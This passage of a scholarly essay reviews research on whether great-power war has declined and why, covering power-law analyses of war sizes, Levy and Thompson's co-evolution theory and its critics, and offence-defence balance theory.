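Siverson and Ward dispute that the long peace was exceptional, concluding that long stretches of peace between major powers are quite ordinary. They date the long peace from 1947 to 1989, or 42 years, and look at each pair of major powers separately, using the Correlates of War list since 1816. By 2000 the pairs had accumulated 2,660 years of peace, of which 881, about a third, fell in what they call consecutive 42-year periods. Counting the Korean War shortens the long peace, and the equivalent share for 33-year periods is 43 per cent.

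Levy asked how likely it was that no two great powers would fight, while Siverson and Ward ask how often any particular two stayed at peace, so their result doesn't refute his figure. Most pairs can stay at peace even when wars between great powers are frequent. Siverson and Ward's periods also overlap heavily, so Britain and France, at peace from 1816 to 1940, contribute 84 of the 881.

Siverson and Ward also argue that pairs like Britain and France were often not friends. The two countries ran arms races against each other and nearly fought over Fashoda in Africa, and around 1860 Britain was building coastal forts against a French invasion. Siverson and Ward add that the United States and Russia had not fought each other since 1789, so their peace began long before either had a nuclear weapon. However, Levy's list includes the foreign intervention in the Russian Civil War, in which American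 troops took part.

They observe, more convincingly, that an average of about 20 pairs of major powers could have fought each other between 1871 and 1913, compared with about 12 between 1947 and 2000. Fewer possible wars should mean fewer actual ones, whatever weapons the powers have. By this measure, the peace of 1871 to 1913 was more remarkable than the peace after 1947.

They also add up the months that pairs of major powers spent at war. The total for 1816 to 1913 is 78 months, while the Korean War alone adds up to 99 because China fought three other major powers at once. That way of counting exaggerates a single war, but Korea also stands out in the death tolls on Levy's list. It killed about 955,000 great-power soldiers, roughly twice as many as the four great-power wars between 1815 and 1914 combined. If Korea counts as a great-power war, the nuclear age began with a deadlier one than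 any fought in the nineteenth century after Napoleon.

### A real decline or a lucky run

The more recent debate is mostly about the sizes of wars, and usually covers all wars between states or all wars of any kind. It started from the work of Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who argued in the mid-twentieth century that wars break out at random and that their sizes follow a power law. Under a power law, larger wars are less common than smaller ones, but their frequency falls slowly as size increases.

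Wars become rarer as their death tolls rise, and an exponent describes how quickly. *On the Decline of War* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2018) gives an exponent of 1.54 for wars between states from 1816 to 1945 and 1.55 for those since. With a value near 1.54, about three in ten wars that reach 10,000 battle deaths will go on to reach 100,000, and about one in twelve will reach a million. A world with many small wars will therefore have an enormous one sooner or later, but it can go a long time without one.

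The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested the idea of a long peace in a 2018 study. According to Spagat and van Weezel, he fitted a power law to the wars between states up to 1945 in the Correlates of War data, then checked whether the same law could have produced the wars since. He could not reject that possibility, and estimated that it would take another 100 to 140 years without a truly huge war before he could. Clauset's later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), finds that Richardson's claims largely hold up under modern methods.

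The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar view by a similar method, comparing power laws fitted to the wars before and after the Second World War. Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?* reports an early version of his argument, in which he said it would take about 150 years after the last major war to be sure of a decline. A simple calculation gives a figure of the same order. If a war on the scale of the First World War comes once every 50 years on average, the chance of going 150 years without one is about 5 per cent.

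Spagat and van Weezel make the same point by counting wars. In their preferred dataset, two of the 362 wars between 1816 and 1945 killed at least as large a share of the world's population as the First World War did, compared with none of the 212 wars from 1946 to 2007. If each later war still had a two in 362 chance of being that deadly, the probability of seeing none in 212 would be 31 per cent, which is far too high to rule out luck.

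If Clauset and Braumoeller are right, the absence of a third world war is not, by itself, evidence that nuclear weapons prevented one. But their tests could not have detected such an effect if it existed. Spagat and van Weezel note that the data fit equally well with a world in which wars of more than five million battle deaths became extremely rare after 1945, because no war since then has come near that size. Nuclear deterrence, if it works, would produce such a world. In his slides in the Dupuy Institute's *The Decline of Conventional War* (2023), Michael Spagat argues more bluntly that the no-change view requires "super human confidence" in extending curves far beyond anything seen since the Second World War.

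Spagat and van Weezel's own tests favour a decline, but the result depends on several choices. They divide deaths by world population, include civil wars and try both 1945 and 1950 as the turning point. They reject the hypothesis of no change for a wide range of war sizes, often at the 1 per cent level, when the break is at 1950, but never reach the usual 5 per cent threshold when it is at 1945. The main reason is that the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War, two of the largest wars relative to population, began between 1945 and 1950, so the later break puts them in the violent period instead of the peaceful one. Without adjusting for population, they get nothing like this result.

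Other researchers arrived at 1950 without choosing it in advance, which matters because moving a turning point until the result improves is bad practice. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård used a method that searches the data for the most likely point of change. An early version of their work favoured 1965, according to Spagat and van Weezel. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and van Weezel, reports that the 2020 version favours 1950. A separate search by Brennen Fagan and others also found changes in 1950 and 1910, and possibly in the 1830s, 1930s and 1990s.

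A change in 1950 fits poorly with the idea that the bomb brought peace as soon as it existed. It fits better with the idea that peace required two nuclear powers, since the Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon in 1949. It also fits an explanation that Spagat and colleagues favour, in which the American, Soviet and Chinese governments learned from the Korean War how destructive it was to change borders by force and how to keep a war limited. These events all happened within about four years, so a list of wars and death tolls cannot be used to separate their effects.

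Spagat and colleagues also replaced the Correlates of War list of wars between states with a dataset called Project Mars. They object that the Correlates of War list leaves out many nineteenth-century wars because it required Britain and France to have recognised both sides as states. It includes no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and shows China at peace until 1884. These omissions make the nineteenth century look calmer and any later decline in war harder to see. Project Mars has 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, each with at least 500 battlefield deaths, compared with 95 in the Correlates of War list.

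In the new data, about 1.34 wars began each year up to 1950. At that rate, about 82 would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. The probability of so few by chance is below one in 10,000. Among wars above the median size of about 4,200 soldiers killed, there were 28 against an expected 40, which has a probability of about 3 per cent. The evidence for a decline is weaker for much larger wars, but it would be weaker even if the decline were real, because the test has less than an even chance of detecting a 30 per cent slowdown around the median size and becomes less sensitive as wars get bigger and fewer.

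Their conclusions also depend on the baseline. In a separate calculation that combines the post-1950 record with earlier experience, the probability of a decline is 91 per cent if the earlier period is 1800 to 1950, and 79 per cent if it is 1900 to 1950.

The best evidence of a decline concerns small and medium-sized wars, many of them between parties that had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear protector. Deterrence between the superpowers does not obviously explain why these wars became rarer. Spagat and colleagues mention the end of decolonisation and United Nations peacekeeping among the later causes. Better military medicine explains part of the fall in deaths, but it could reduce the number of wars counted only by keeping some conflicts below the threshold for inclusion. The nuclear explanation should be strongest for wars between great powers, but there are too few of these for these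 methods to establish much.

*Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025), a working paper from Royal Holloway, uses Levy's data to study more cases. It tests whether the rate at which great-power wars broke out in Western Europe has changed since 1495, and finds a sustained decline that began well before 1945. The paper challenges accounts that attribute the peace since the Second World War solely to nuclear deterrence, and it warns against extending its result to the rest of the world.

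The word "solely" matters because the bomb cannot have started a decline that began before it, but it could still have helped to keep the rate low or prevented another break in the trend like the one between 1914 and 1945. The paper's focus on Western Europe also leaves the hardest case open. After 1945, the main danger of a great-power war was between the United States and the Soviet Union, while France, Britain and West Germany were allies. The long decline in war in Western Europe gives some reason to think that France and Germany would have stayed at peace without nuclear weapons, but much less reason to think that the United States and the Soviet Union would have.

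## Jack Levy's structural account: weapons, states and war change together

Great-power war became rarer long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, so nuclear weapons can't fully explain the decline. Levy left causes out of his 1983 study of the war record. He took them up in *The Arc of War* (Levy and Thompson, 2011), which he wrote with William Thompson, a political scientist at Indiana University, and which covers nearly ten thousand years of fighting. They write that war is persistent but not constant, and they wanted a single theory of why it is more frequent or deadly in some times and places than in others.

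Levy and Thompson follow six things: war, weaponry, military organisation, political organisation, political economy and the threat environment. Political economy means how a society produces its wealth, and the threat environment is the danger a state faces from its neighbours. A large change in one of the six usually causes changes in the others, which in turn affect the first, a process they call co-evolution. Any of the six can start a round of change, but in their own summary of *The Arc of War* (2012), they call political economy "first among equals" because the revolutions in farming and industry transformed everything else.

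They identify three periods when war changed unusually fast. The first came in southern Mesopotamia around 3000 BCE, as cities and states formed, and the second in the eastern Mediterranean and China in the last five centuries BCE. The third, centred on Europe, lasted from about 1500 to 1945 and produced the great powers and their wars.

### From larger armies to fewer wars

Europe around 1500 had many rulers close enough to attack one another, and none strong enough to control the rest. A ruler who neglected his army could lose his territory, so rulers recruited more soldiers and bought better weapons. When one of them tried to dominate the region, the others had to copy his army or be militarily weaker than him. Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in 1494 with perhaps 25,000 men. Two centuries later, Louis XIV had more than 300,000 under arms.

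Soldiers need pay and food, so governments taxed more, borrowed more and hired officials to do both. The English parliament created the Bank of England in 1694 to finance a war against Louis XIV, and Britain introduced its first income tax in 1799 to pay for the war against revolutionary France. A state that could raise more money could field a larger army, which frightened its neighbours into doing the same. Up to this point the process reinforces itself and leads to frequent wars.

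But each round also made the next war more expensive. A government that could tax and conscript a whole nation could keep fighting until the nation was exhausted, and from the nineteenth century industry supplied enough weapons for wars on that scale. Levy and Thompson argue that preparing for and fighting a war between industrial states eventually cost more than a state could expect to gain, which made such wars less likely.

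Rising costs plausibly restrained rulers well before the industrial age, since on Levy's count great-power wars were already much less common in the eighteenth century than in the sixteenth. A king who hired 20,000 men for one summer could do it again the next year, while a government that had borrowed for a decade to pay for a war needed time to recover. But cost did not restrain the governments that started an industrial war in 1914, most of which expected it to be short.

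Levy and Thompson limit the argument to wars between highly industrialised states. They expect powerful states to go on intervening in weak ones, where they lose much less by fighting. They also use the theory to explain civil wars. The European states that survived centuries of competition had built strong governments and close ties with their citizens. Many states elsewhere formed later and under less pressure, so they provide fewer services, inspire less loyalty and are more likely to face rebellion.

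### What follows for weapons

If Levy and Thompson are right, weapons are partly an effect of rivalry. The United States, for example, began its atomic programme because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Since rivalry causes both arming and fighting, a new weapon that appears shortly before a war may not have caused it.

The same caution applies to peace, because a Cold War without the bomb would have differed in other ways too. The United States and the Soviet Union might have kept much larger conventional forces in Europe, and a war between them would still have looked ruinous. The bomb may have greatly increased the damage they expected from a war, but the fact that they never fought one does not show by how much.

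Ferguson, an anthropologist, plays down weapons more than Levy and Thompson do. He reviewed their book in a roundtable, Russett, Ferguson and colleagues (2013), *The Arc of War*. Levy and Thompson treat hunting tools and skills as a precondition of the first wars. Ferguson replies that people carried out the worst known massacres of Neolithic Europe, at Talheim and Herxheim in Germany, with their woodworking adzes. In the southern Levant, roughly from modern Israel to southern Syria, there is no clear evidence of war between about 13,100 and 3200 BCE, although people there hunted and later farmed. He thinks they had a working system of trade, shared ritual and recognised authority, which Egyptian conquest destroyed. Missing evidence does not prove that nobody fought, but the contrast with Europe suggests that tools alone explain little about why wars began.

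Levy's pattern of rarer and more severe wars also follows from rising cost, as the calculation from the first section shows. A state attacks if *pV* − *C* > *S*, which means that it fights only over prizes worth more than

(*S* + *C*) / *p*.

If a state values peace at 20 and has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would bring losses of 30, it gains by fighting for any prize worth more than 83. If the losses rise to 50, the prize has to be worth more than 117. Disputes over prizes between 83 and 117 then no longer lead to war, but each war that still happens brings losses of 50 instead of 30. A weapon that increases the losses from war can therefore make wars less frequent but more destructive.

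Levy accepts that the cost of war can help keep the peace, though his story about the optimists of 1912 can suggest otherwise. In their reply to the roundtable, he and Thompson name the enormous increase in that cost, from nuclear weapons and other advanced technologies, as a prime reason for the decline of war between major states. In their summary they write that "almost no one expects" a war between the leading powers in the foreseeable future. They differ from inventors such as Fulton and Nobel, who each expected one device to end war quickly. In *The Arc of War*, the cost builds up over centuries, through taxes and factories as much as weapons, and the two deadliest wars come near the end.

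### Criticisms of *The Arc of War*

Ferguson liked much of the book. The other two reviewers, the military historians Stephen Morillo and Clifford Rogers, did not.

Rogers and Morillo both doubt that anyone could test the theory of co-evolution. Rogers points out that nobody believes its opposite, that the six factors never affect one another. Morillo adds that the theory allows so many connections that almost any evidence fits it. Levy and Thompson answer that the reviewers themselves thought many specific claims in the book were false, which would be impossible if it made none. They give examples of testable claims, such as that industrial states have become less likely to fight one another. That is a fair defence of those claims, but a reader could accept that war between industrial states costs too much without accepting anything about co-evolution.

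Rogers also questions how the book ranks its factors. Levy and Thompson give weapons and military organisation less weight than the threat environment. But when one state acquires a better weapon, its neighbours' threat environment changes by definition, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. He adds that historians generally think the heavy infantry of ancient Greece helped to spread political power among citizens, which would make a military change a cause of political change. The reply does not address this criticism, which weakens any argument from the book that weapons matter less than politics.

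The dates are also a problem. If political economy comes first, the great change in warfare should follow industrialisation, and Morillo thinks it should start around 1800. Rogers finds more revolutionary change in European warfare in the two centuries before 1500 than in the two after. Levy and Thompson reply that they never tied the three fast periods to changes in the economy, and that industry transformed a process already under way. This reply defends their chronology but somewhat weakens the claim that political economy comes first. In Europe, rivalry between neighbours seems to have started the process, and industry began to contribute three centuries later.

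Rogers's most detailed criticism is of the war counts. The book's chart shows two great-power wars between 1850 and 1899, but there were at least four, from the Crimean War to the Franco-Prussian War. Rogers counts seven if China is included as a great power in those years. He would also split the Napoleonic Wars into six, which would bring the nineteenth-century total to 13, more than Levy's total for the eighteenth. Splitting earlier coalition wars in the same way, however, would raise the totals for earlier centuries too. Levy and Thompson reply that the decline is clear if one counts by century, with 25, 17, 11, 3 and 5 wars from the sixteenth to the twentieth. Their nineteenth-century figure still leaves out two of the wars that Rogers listed. Including them would raise it to five, the same as the twentieth-century figure, so the decline would stop around 1800.

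The death figures have a different flaw. According to Rogers, Levy used casualty estimates, which include the wounded, for wars before 1815 and death estimates for later wars. For the Franco-Prussian War, for example, the older source gives about 664,000 casualties, while Levy gives 180,000 deaths. Counting the wounded makes the early wars look deadlier than they were, so correcting the figures should usually make the rise in severity steeper. But mixing the two measures makes any precise comparison across 1815 unreliable. Rogers also notes that total losses in great-power wars fell slightly, from 3.8 million in the seventeenth century to 3.5 million in the eighteenth, though the average war became deadlier because there were fewer wars.

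Even Rogers accepts that the cost of war rose hugely in the first half of the twentieth century and that great-power war then became much rarer. He thinks these changes are too large for errors in the data to explain, but he rejects the attempt to present them as the end of a trend lasting five centuries or five thousand years.

Ferguson mainly objects to how Levy and Thompson explain weak states. They attribute the weakness to wars those states did not fight, while Ferguson stresses the effects of colonial rule. The armies Europeans first met in much of Africa, southern Asia and the Americas were more formidable than later armies there. Conquest then wrecked the economies and governments that had supported the earlier armies. Levy and Thompson concede that the question needs more work, and suggest that Europe's military changes made colonial conquest easier in the first place.

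### Changed attitudes

Morillo's broadest criticism is that the book leaves out culture. He thinks major war declined because people came to see its costs and benefits differently, and that perceptions matter as much as the costs themselves. The political scientist John Mueller has made the best-known case for such a change. In *War and Ideas*, he writes that if he had published *Retreat from Doomsday* in 1889 instead of 1989, reviewers would have mocked the idea that an institution as "beautiful, honorable, holy, sublime, heroic" as war could disappear. He was still defending the idea twenty years later, in *War Has Almost Ceased to Exist* (Mueller, 2009).

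The change he describes is real. Before 1914, respectable writers praised war as good for a nation's character, and hardly any government would do so now. In Gleditsch, Pinker and colleagues (2013), *The Forum*, a journal debate on the decline of war, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that attitudes can change without any change in human nature. In his view, people evolved violent tendencies that particular circumstances trigger, but also self-control, empathy, a sense of fairness and the ability to invent ways of reducing violence.

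Levy and Thompson accept that attitudes matter but argue that they are largely a product of material conditions, so that people came to hate war because it had become so destructive. The timing fits their argument well, since opinion in Europe turned sharply against war after 1918.

The 1930s are harder for both sides to explain. Germany, Britain and France had all suffered terribly in the First World War, yet Hitler's government wanted another war while Britain and France dreaded one. The destructiveness of war alone cannot explain that difference, so attitudes must have some effect of their own. But the Second World War also shows that attitudes are a weak safeguard, because peace depended on the European great power most willing to fight.

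Changed attitudes may also affect how governments present war more than whether they fight. *Is War in Decline?*, a review of the research, reaches this conclusion about international norms, laws and institutions. *Is War Really on the Decline?* (2014), published by Political Violence at a Glance, notes that governments rarely declare war any more. Russia, for example, called its 2022 invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation".

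### The profits of peace

The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in Cato Unbound's *Two Questions* (2011) that modern states fight less because trade is now very often more profitable than plunder. Andrew Mack, in the same debate, also credits trade, along with democracy and peacekeeping. He rejects the idea that nuclear weapons explain the decline in war, because nuclear powers have fought many wars. That objection fails because most of those wars were against opponents without nuclear weapons.

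Azar Gat, a historian of war at Tel Aviv University, has developed a broader version of the economic argument. Unlike Levy and Thompson, he argues that wars have declined because peace has become more profitable, rather than because war has become more costly, according to the university's summary, *New study on the decline of wars* (2013). In the example of the state that could gain 30 by attacking and valued peace at 20, industrial growth would raise the value of peace to 35 while the cost of war stayed the same.

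His best evidence is the timing of the long periods of peace between the great powers. *Is War Declining*, an essay on his book, lists the three longest: 1815 to 1854, 1871 to 1914, and the years since 1945. All three came after industrialisation began, and the first two came before nuclear weapons. Austria and Prussia fought a third to a quarter as much in the century after 1815 as in the eighteenth century. Neither was a democracy, so the spread of democracy cannot explain why they fought less.

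Whether war has become deadlier depends on the measure. Gat says it has not. Levy and Thompson use absolute battle deaths, which Morillo considers virtually meaningless without adjusting for population. The Thirty Years' War probably killed a larger share of the people in the German lands than the Second World War did, which supports Gat's claim. His claim is much less convincing for a nuclear war, which could kill a larger share than either.

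The early dates are a problem for him too. In 1815, Austria and Prussia had little modern industry, so the profits of industrial peace can hardly explain why they stopped fighting so soon. The diplomacy of the peace settlement after Napoleon might explain it better.

The First World War is the usual objection to any commercial explanation of peace, because Britain and Germany traded heavily and fought anyway. Gat treats the two world wars as interruptions of a peace that has been growing since 1815, which is possible, but they killed more soldiers than all the other wars on Levy's list. Levy and Thompson add in the forum that commerce and strong states have sometimes helped wars to escalate. Trade paid for much of the armament in the European competition. Gartzke, Spagat and colleagues (2025) debated an article by Gat in *Is the decline of war a delusion?*, an exchange with sixteen contributors,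 including Thompson.

### Two superpowers, then one

Political Violence at a Glance reports that the prevailing explanation for the decline of war between states is the distribution of power. During the Cold War, that distribution was bipolar, with only two dominant powers. Kenneth Waltz argued that such a system is stable because each power can see where the danger lies and neither depends on its allies for survival. In 1914, by contrast, Germany went to war partly because it feared losing Austria-Hungary, its only reliable great-power ally. The United States and the Soviet Union could survive the loss of an ally, and sometimes lost one without going to war with each other.

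Bipolarity ended with the Soviet Union in 1991 but the long peace continued, so bipolarity cannot fully explain it. Its effects before 1991 are hard to separate from those of nuclear weapons, and it did not prevent the Korean War.

After 1991, some scholars credited great-power peace to American primacy, meaning that the United States was too strong for any other state to hope to replace it as leader. This is peace by dominance, the third route in the first section. William Wohlforth argued that such a system is peaceful because no state can compete for first place. Nuno Monteiro disagreed, arguing that a single superpower is likely to be drawn into wars with weaker states, as the United States was in Iraq and Afghanistan. Germany and Japan support the case for primacy, since both were former great powers with a history of conquest and both accepted American protection without building nuclear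 weapons. But primacy cannot explain why the Soviet Union, which was outside American control, never fought the United States during the Cold War.

Bradley Thayer, who has defended American primacy as a source of peace, is much less hopeful than Pinker. In the 2013 forum, he argues that the peaceful forces Pinker describes do not prevail outside the West, or even fully within it, and that optimists neglect the causes of conflict in the international system. He cites the growing competition between China and the United States as an example.

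These explanations also lead to different forecasts about China's rise. If American primacy has kept the peace, the risk of war should grow as China catches up. If Levy and Thompson are right that the cost of war discourages it, peace is more likely to last as China grows stronger, because war would cost both countries more. Gat's explanation gives a mixed forecast, because China has gained enormously from trade but might, in his view, offer an alternative form of modernity that could disrupt the peace.

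## Weapons that favour attack or defence

Levy and Thompson explain peace by the growing losses that war brings to everyone who fights. A weapon can also shift the offence-defence balance, which is how easy or cheap it is to attack compared with defending. If war is more likely when attacking is easy, a weapon that stops attackers should help to keep the peace.

### Why easy attack should lead to war

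The political scientist George Quester made this argument in a 1977 history of offence and defence. Most later writers use the version in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978). A state that arms for its own protection usually makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm as well, even if none of them wants a war. Jervis argued that this problem is worse when attack has the advantage over defence, and when governments cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Cautious states can protect themselves without frightening their neighbours if defence is strong and easy to recognise, as with a fortress, which cannot be used to invade. But if attack is strong and all weapons look alike, even cautious states have reason to prepare to strike first.

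*Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) lists ten ways in which easy conquest leads to war. The most direct is that states expect to lose little by trying to expand. In the example from the first section, a state with a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and losses of 50 from fighting, expected only 10 from attacking and preferred a peace worth 20. A weapon that raises its chance to 80 per cent makes attack worth 30, more than peace. States that want only safety may expand too, because their borders no longer protect them and they want a buffer or a secure supply of raw materials.

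When attack works better than defence, neighbouring states arm and keep more soldiers ready in peacetime, because an invader might win before they could call up reserves. In 1913 the French general Joseph Joffre asked for a larger standing army, arguing that a war would be decided before the reservists arrived. States also spend more of their money on offensive forces, which makes conquest even easier.

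Crises become shorter and more dangerous when weapons favour attack. Suppose a surprise attack could turn a disadvantage of one to two into an advantage of two to one. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to conquer, the surprise achieves little. If it needs only one and a half times as many, the surprise may decide the war. Governments then have less time to negotiate and more reason to hide their plans, and they are more tempted to seize what they want and present their rivals with a fait accompli.

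Leaders who wrongly believe that attack is easy create all the same dangers, because they behave as if it were. Van Evera accepts that easy attack has one benefit. States that fear a quick conquest help one another sooner, while states that trust their defences may abandon a victim, as Britain and France did in the 1930s. He thinks the dangers of easy attack outweigh this benefit.

### Levy's objections

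In a 1984 article, *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology*, Levy found that scholars gave the phrase "offensive/defensive balance" several meanings and switched between them without noticing. A hypothesis that made sense under one definition could be implausible or circular under another. The table shows how four of these definitions change the claim that war is more likely when attack has the advantage.

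| Definition of the balance | How to measure it | What the claim then amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of conquest | How much territory attackers take | A real prediction about how often wars occur, but a circular one about whether attackers win |
| Relative cost | What an attacker must spend to overcome each unit of spending on defence | Mostly a claim about arms races, since a rich state can attack even when the ratio is poor |
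| Type of weapon | Whether weapons add more to mobility or to firepower | Incomplete without a reason why mobile weapons make governments attack |
| Incentive to strike first | The gain from attacking instead of waiting to be attacked | Close to true by definition for pre-emptive war, and silent about wars that begin without fear of an imminent attack |

The same weapon can also be offensive under one definition and defensive under another. Missiles that can destroy an air force on its runways create a strong incentive to strike first, but they cannot occupy a province. A historian who calls them offensive because of that incentive cannot infer from the label that they make conquest easier. Classifying weapons by type is also difficult, because most serve both roles. The usual rule is that attackers need mobility and defenders need firepower, yet artillery also clears the way for an assault,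 and defenders often use a mobile reserve to stop one.

Nuclear weapons make it even harder to say whether a weapon favours attack or defence. Before 1945, an enemy usually had to defeat a state's army to reach its population or take its territory. A nuclear-armed enemy can destroy cities without defeating the army first. Offence therefore seems to have a complete advantage, because no government can shield its cities from a large nuclear attack, but defence seems to have one too, because nobody can safely conquer a country that would retaliate. Jervis called this the equivalent of defence having the upper hand, although the effect he was describing is deterrence. Even a missile shield, usually considered a defensive weapon, could encourage its owner to attack by reducing the retaliation it expects.

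Levy also compared how historians had classified the balance over eight centuries and found that they disagreed too much for their classifications to be reliable. Judging a whole era means weighing technologies that favoured attack against others that favoured defence, such as railways and quick-firing rifles, and there is no agreed way to do this. Historians who instead judge the balance by which side won risk assuming what they want to explain. Levy concluded that the concept was too vague for theoretical or historical use, but that some of its parts, especially the incentive to strike first, were worth studying separately.

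### Testing the theory on European wars

The political scientist James Fearon accepted much of this, so in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* he judges the balance by how wars unfold instead of by the weapons used. When opponents are roughly equal, long and indecisive wars indicate that defence has the advantage, while short wars that end in decisive battles indicate that attack does. Levy had accepted this kind of measure for predicting how often wars happen, but not for predicting who wins them.

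Fearon applied the test to Levy's list. Between 1648 and 1789 great powers fought 20 wars against one another, about one every seven years, with a median length of six years. Engineers had learned to build fortresses that could resist cannon, and an army that marched past one left its supplies exposed, so campaigns became a series of sieges. Frederick the Great complained that the most a prince could hope for was a small frontier town, or land that would not pay the interest on the cost of taking it. The four great-power wars between 1815 and 1913 had a median length of about five months. By this measure, attack was easier in the nineteenth century, and great-power war was less than a third as frequent.

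Four wars are too few for a reliable measure, and other things changed after 1815, including the diplomacy of the peace settlement. Still, the theory predicts more war in the later period, and there was much less.

Fearon's explanation is that easy attack also makes war a bigger gamble. He illustrates this with a state that controls a share *x* of its region and values that share at √*x*. The square root means that it cares more about keeping its last province than about gaining another. If war ends in total victory or total defeat with equal chances, the expected value of fighting is

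½ × √1 + ½ × √0 = 0.5.

The state would get the same value from holding 25 per cent of the region in peace, since √0.25 is 0.5. If the war could also end in a stalemate that leaves the state with half, and all three results are equally likely, the expected value rises to about 0.57, which equals holding 32 per cent in peace. If its rival has the same preferences, any division between 25 and 75 per cent prevents a war when wars are decisive, but only divisions between 32 and 68 per cent do so when wars often end in stalemate. Decisive weapons leave more room for a settlement because each side has more to lose.

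The fate of defeated rulers fits this explanation. Fearon finds no great-power monarch who lost his throne by losing a war between 1648 and the French Revolution. After Napoleon, defeat often brought occupation, revolution or the end of the regime. He cites a study covering 1815 to 1975 in which 44 per cent of the regimes that started a war and lost it fell violently within three years of its end. Railways and mass armies were part of the reason, but rulers now also had to justify a defeat to their own people.

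Van Evera replies that the argument is logically sound but that hardly any policymaker on record has treated the strength of attack as a reason for caution. He judges each period separately on its military conditions and diplomacy, compares these judgments with the amount of war, and reaches the opposite result from Fearon.

| Years | Military conditions favoured | Leaders thought military and diplomatic conditions favoured | War among great powers |
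|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Neither clearly | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–45 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Beliefs match the amount of war almost perfectly in this table. But the entries are Van Evera's own estimates, and he made them knowing when the wars had happened. The estimates also take account of diplomacy, such as whether Britain was likely to help the weaker side. Fearon objects that counting diplomacy comes close to saying that war is rarer when states act to prevent it.

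Van Evera and Fearon agree on the facts about the years after 1815 but classify the period differently, which supports Levy's complaint. Van Evera says defenders had the advantage because conservative governments had abandoned Napoleon's mass armies. Fearon answers that when every government knows how to raise a mass army and none keeps one, whoever raises one first has an enormous advantage in attack.

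Geography gives the theory better support. Distance generally helps a defender, and of 67 wars between states since 1815, 59 were between countries that shared a border or lay less than 150 miles apart by sea. Neighbours also have more to quarrel about, so the defensive advantage of distance may not fully explain the pattern.

### The belief in attack before 1914

Supporters of the theory rely most on the First World War. As Bloch had predicted, modern firepower favoured the defence. Railways did too, because a defender could bring up reserves on its own lines while the attacker had to advance on foot past destroyed track. On 22 August 1914, about 27,000 French soldiers died, many in attacks across open ground.

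Yet all the European powers had adopted plans for attack. Van Evera argues that officers persuaded civilian leaders that the next war would be short and that the side on the offensive would win. Alliances changed as a result. Russia planned to defend itself by attacking, and Britain and France could not risk its defeat, so they felt unable to insist that it stay on the defensive. In the July crisis Russia mobilised early for fear of falling behind, and Germany's plan required it to invade Belgium and France almost at once.

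If the theory is about the actual balance between attack and defence, 1914 is strong evidence against it, because defence was strong and a general war happened anyway. The case supports only the version about beliefs, and even that has two problems.

Belief that attack had the advantage was at its height from about 1890, but Europe's great powers did not fight one another for the next 24 years. Van Evera's table does not show this gap because it treats 1890 to 1918 as a single period of "high" warfare. Fearon's idea that war is a bigger gamble when attack is favoured may explain the delay. Leaders who expected the loser to lose everything may have put off war until a crisis made waiting look even riskier.

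The other question is whether German leaders believed that attack had the advantage. The political scientist Keir Lieber argues, using documents that became available after the Cold War, that the German general staff expected a long and terrible war and chose it anyway. If he is right, Germany's aims, or its fear of Russia's growth, mattered more than the supposed ease of attack. But the German plan aimed to defeat France within about six weeks, and it is hard to see why the government would have accepted a war on two fronts without some hope that the plan would work. Belief in attack probably explains how quickly the crisis escalated in its final week better than it explains the decision to risk a war.

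Scholars also developed much of the theory from this case, as Fearon points out, so its good fit with 1914 is weak confirmation.

### When easy conquest ends a rivalry

If attack becomes easy enough, one side may conquer the other and end their rivalry for good. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe model this mathematically in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. In their model, two equal states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The winner of a war takes everything and no longer needs an army, while the loser gets nothing from then on.

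In the simplest version of the model, the payoffs imply that attacking a peaceful rival is worthwhile when

*pw* > *δ*(1 − *a*) + *γ*/2.

Here *p* is the attacker's chance of winning, *w* measures the yearly benefit of victory after the costs of war, *δ* is the weight a state gives to next year compared with this year, *a* is the share of its resources that it spends on arms, and *γ* is the value of whatever the two states dispute. Suppose that *w* is 1.4, *δ* is 0.9 and *γ* is 0.2. A state that spends a tenth of its resources on arms will attack only if its chance of winning is above 65 per cent. If it spends four-tenths, the threshold falls to 46 per cent, because higher arms spending makes peace worth less to the state.

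Bressler and colleagues find that the states in their model are worst off at intermediate levels of offensive advantage. When defence is very strong, states need few arms and stay at peace, which is the best result. As attack becomes easier, deterring it takes more and more arms. Extra arms improve a state's chances most when neither attack nor defence has an advantage, so spending in a war peaks there. Wars in this middle range are also long. When attack is very strong, war is likely but short, and size matters less than moving first.

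Bressler and colleagues use ancient China as an example, as does Van Evera. Van Evera counts about two hundred Chinese states in the eighth century BCE, seven in the late fifth and one in the late third, and takes this as evidence that stronger attack led to more war. Bressler and colleagues stress that the wars between states stopped after the ruler of Qin conquered his remaining rivals in nine years.

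The result depends on what the model leaves out. It measures a state's expected payoff before anyone knows who will win, and that average can be high even though the losing state disappears. It also has only two states, so a single victory ends all rivalry, whereas the conqueror of one great power in 1914 or 1939 would still have faced several others. And leaders deciding whether to fight often mistake a middling advantage, which is the dangerous kind, for one that will bring quick victory. The paper lists invasions that were supposed to be swift and turned into years of attrition, from Japan's attack on Korea in 1592 to Iraq's attack on Iran in 1980.

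### A condition for war

In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden (2021) keeps the offence-defence balance as an explanation but gives it a smaller role. He argues that rivalry has political causes, such as fear, ambition or ideology, and that the balance affects whether a state already inclined to attack thinks it can succeed without unacceptable losses. Better tanks might therefore lead a government that already wanted its neighbour's land to invade, but not a state with no such aim, such as Switzerland.

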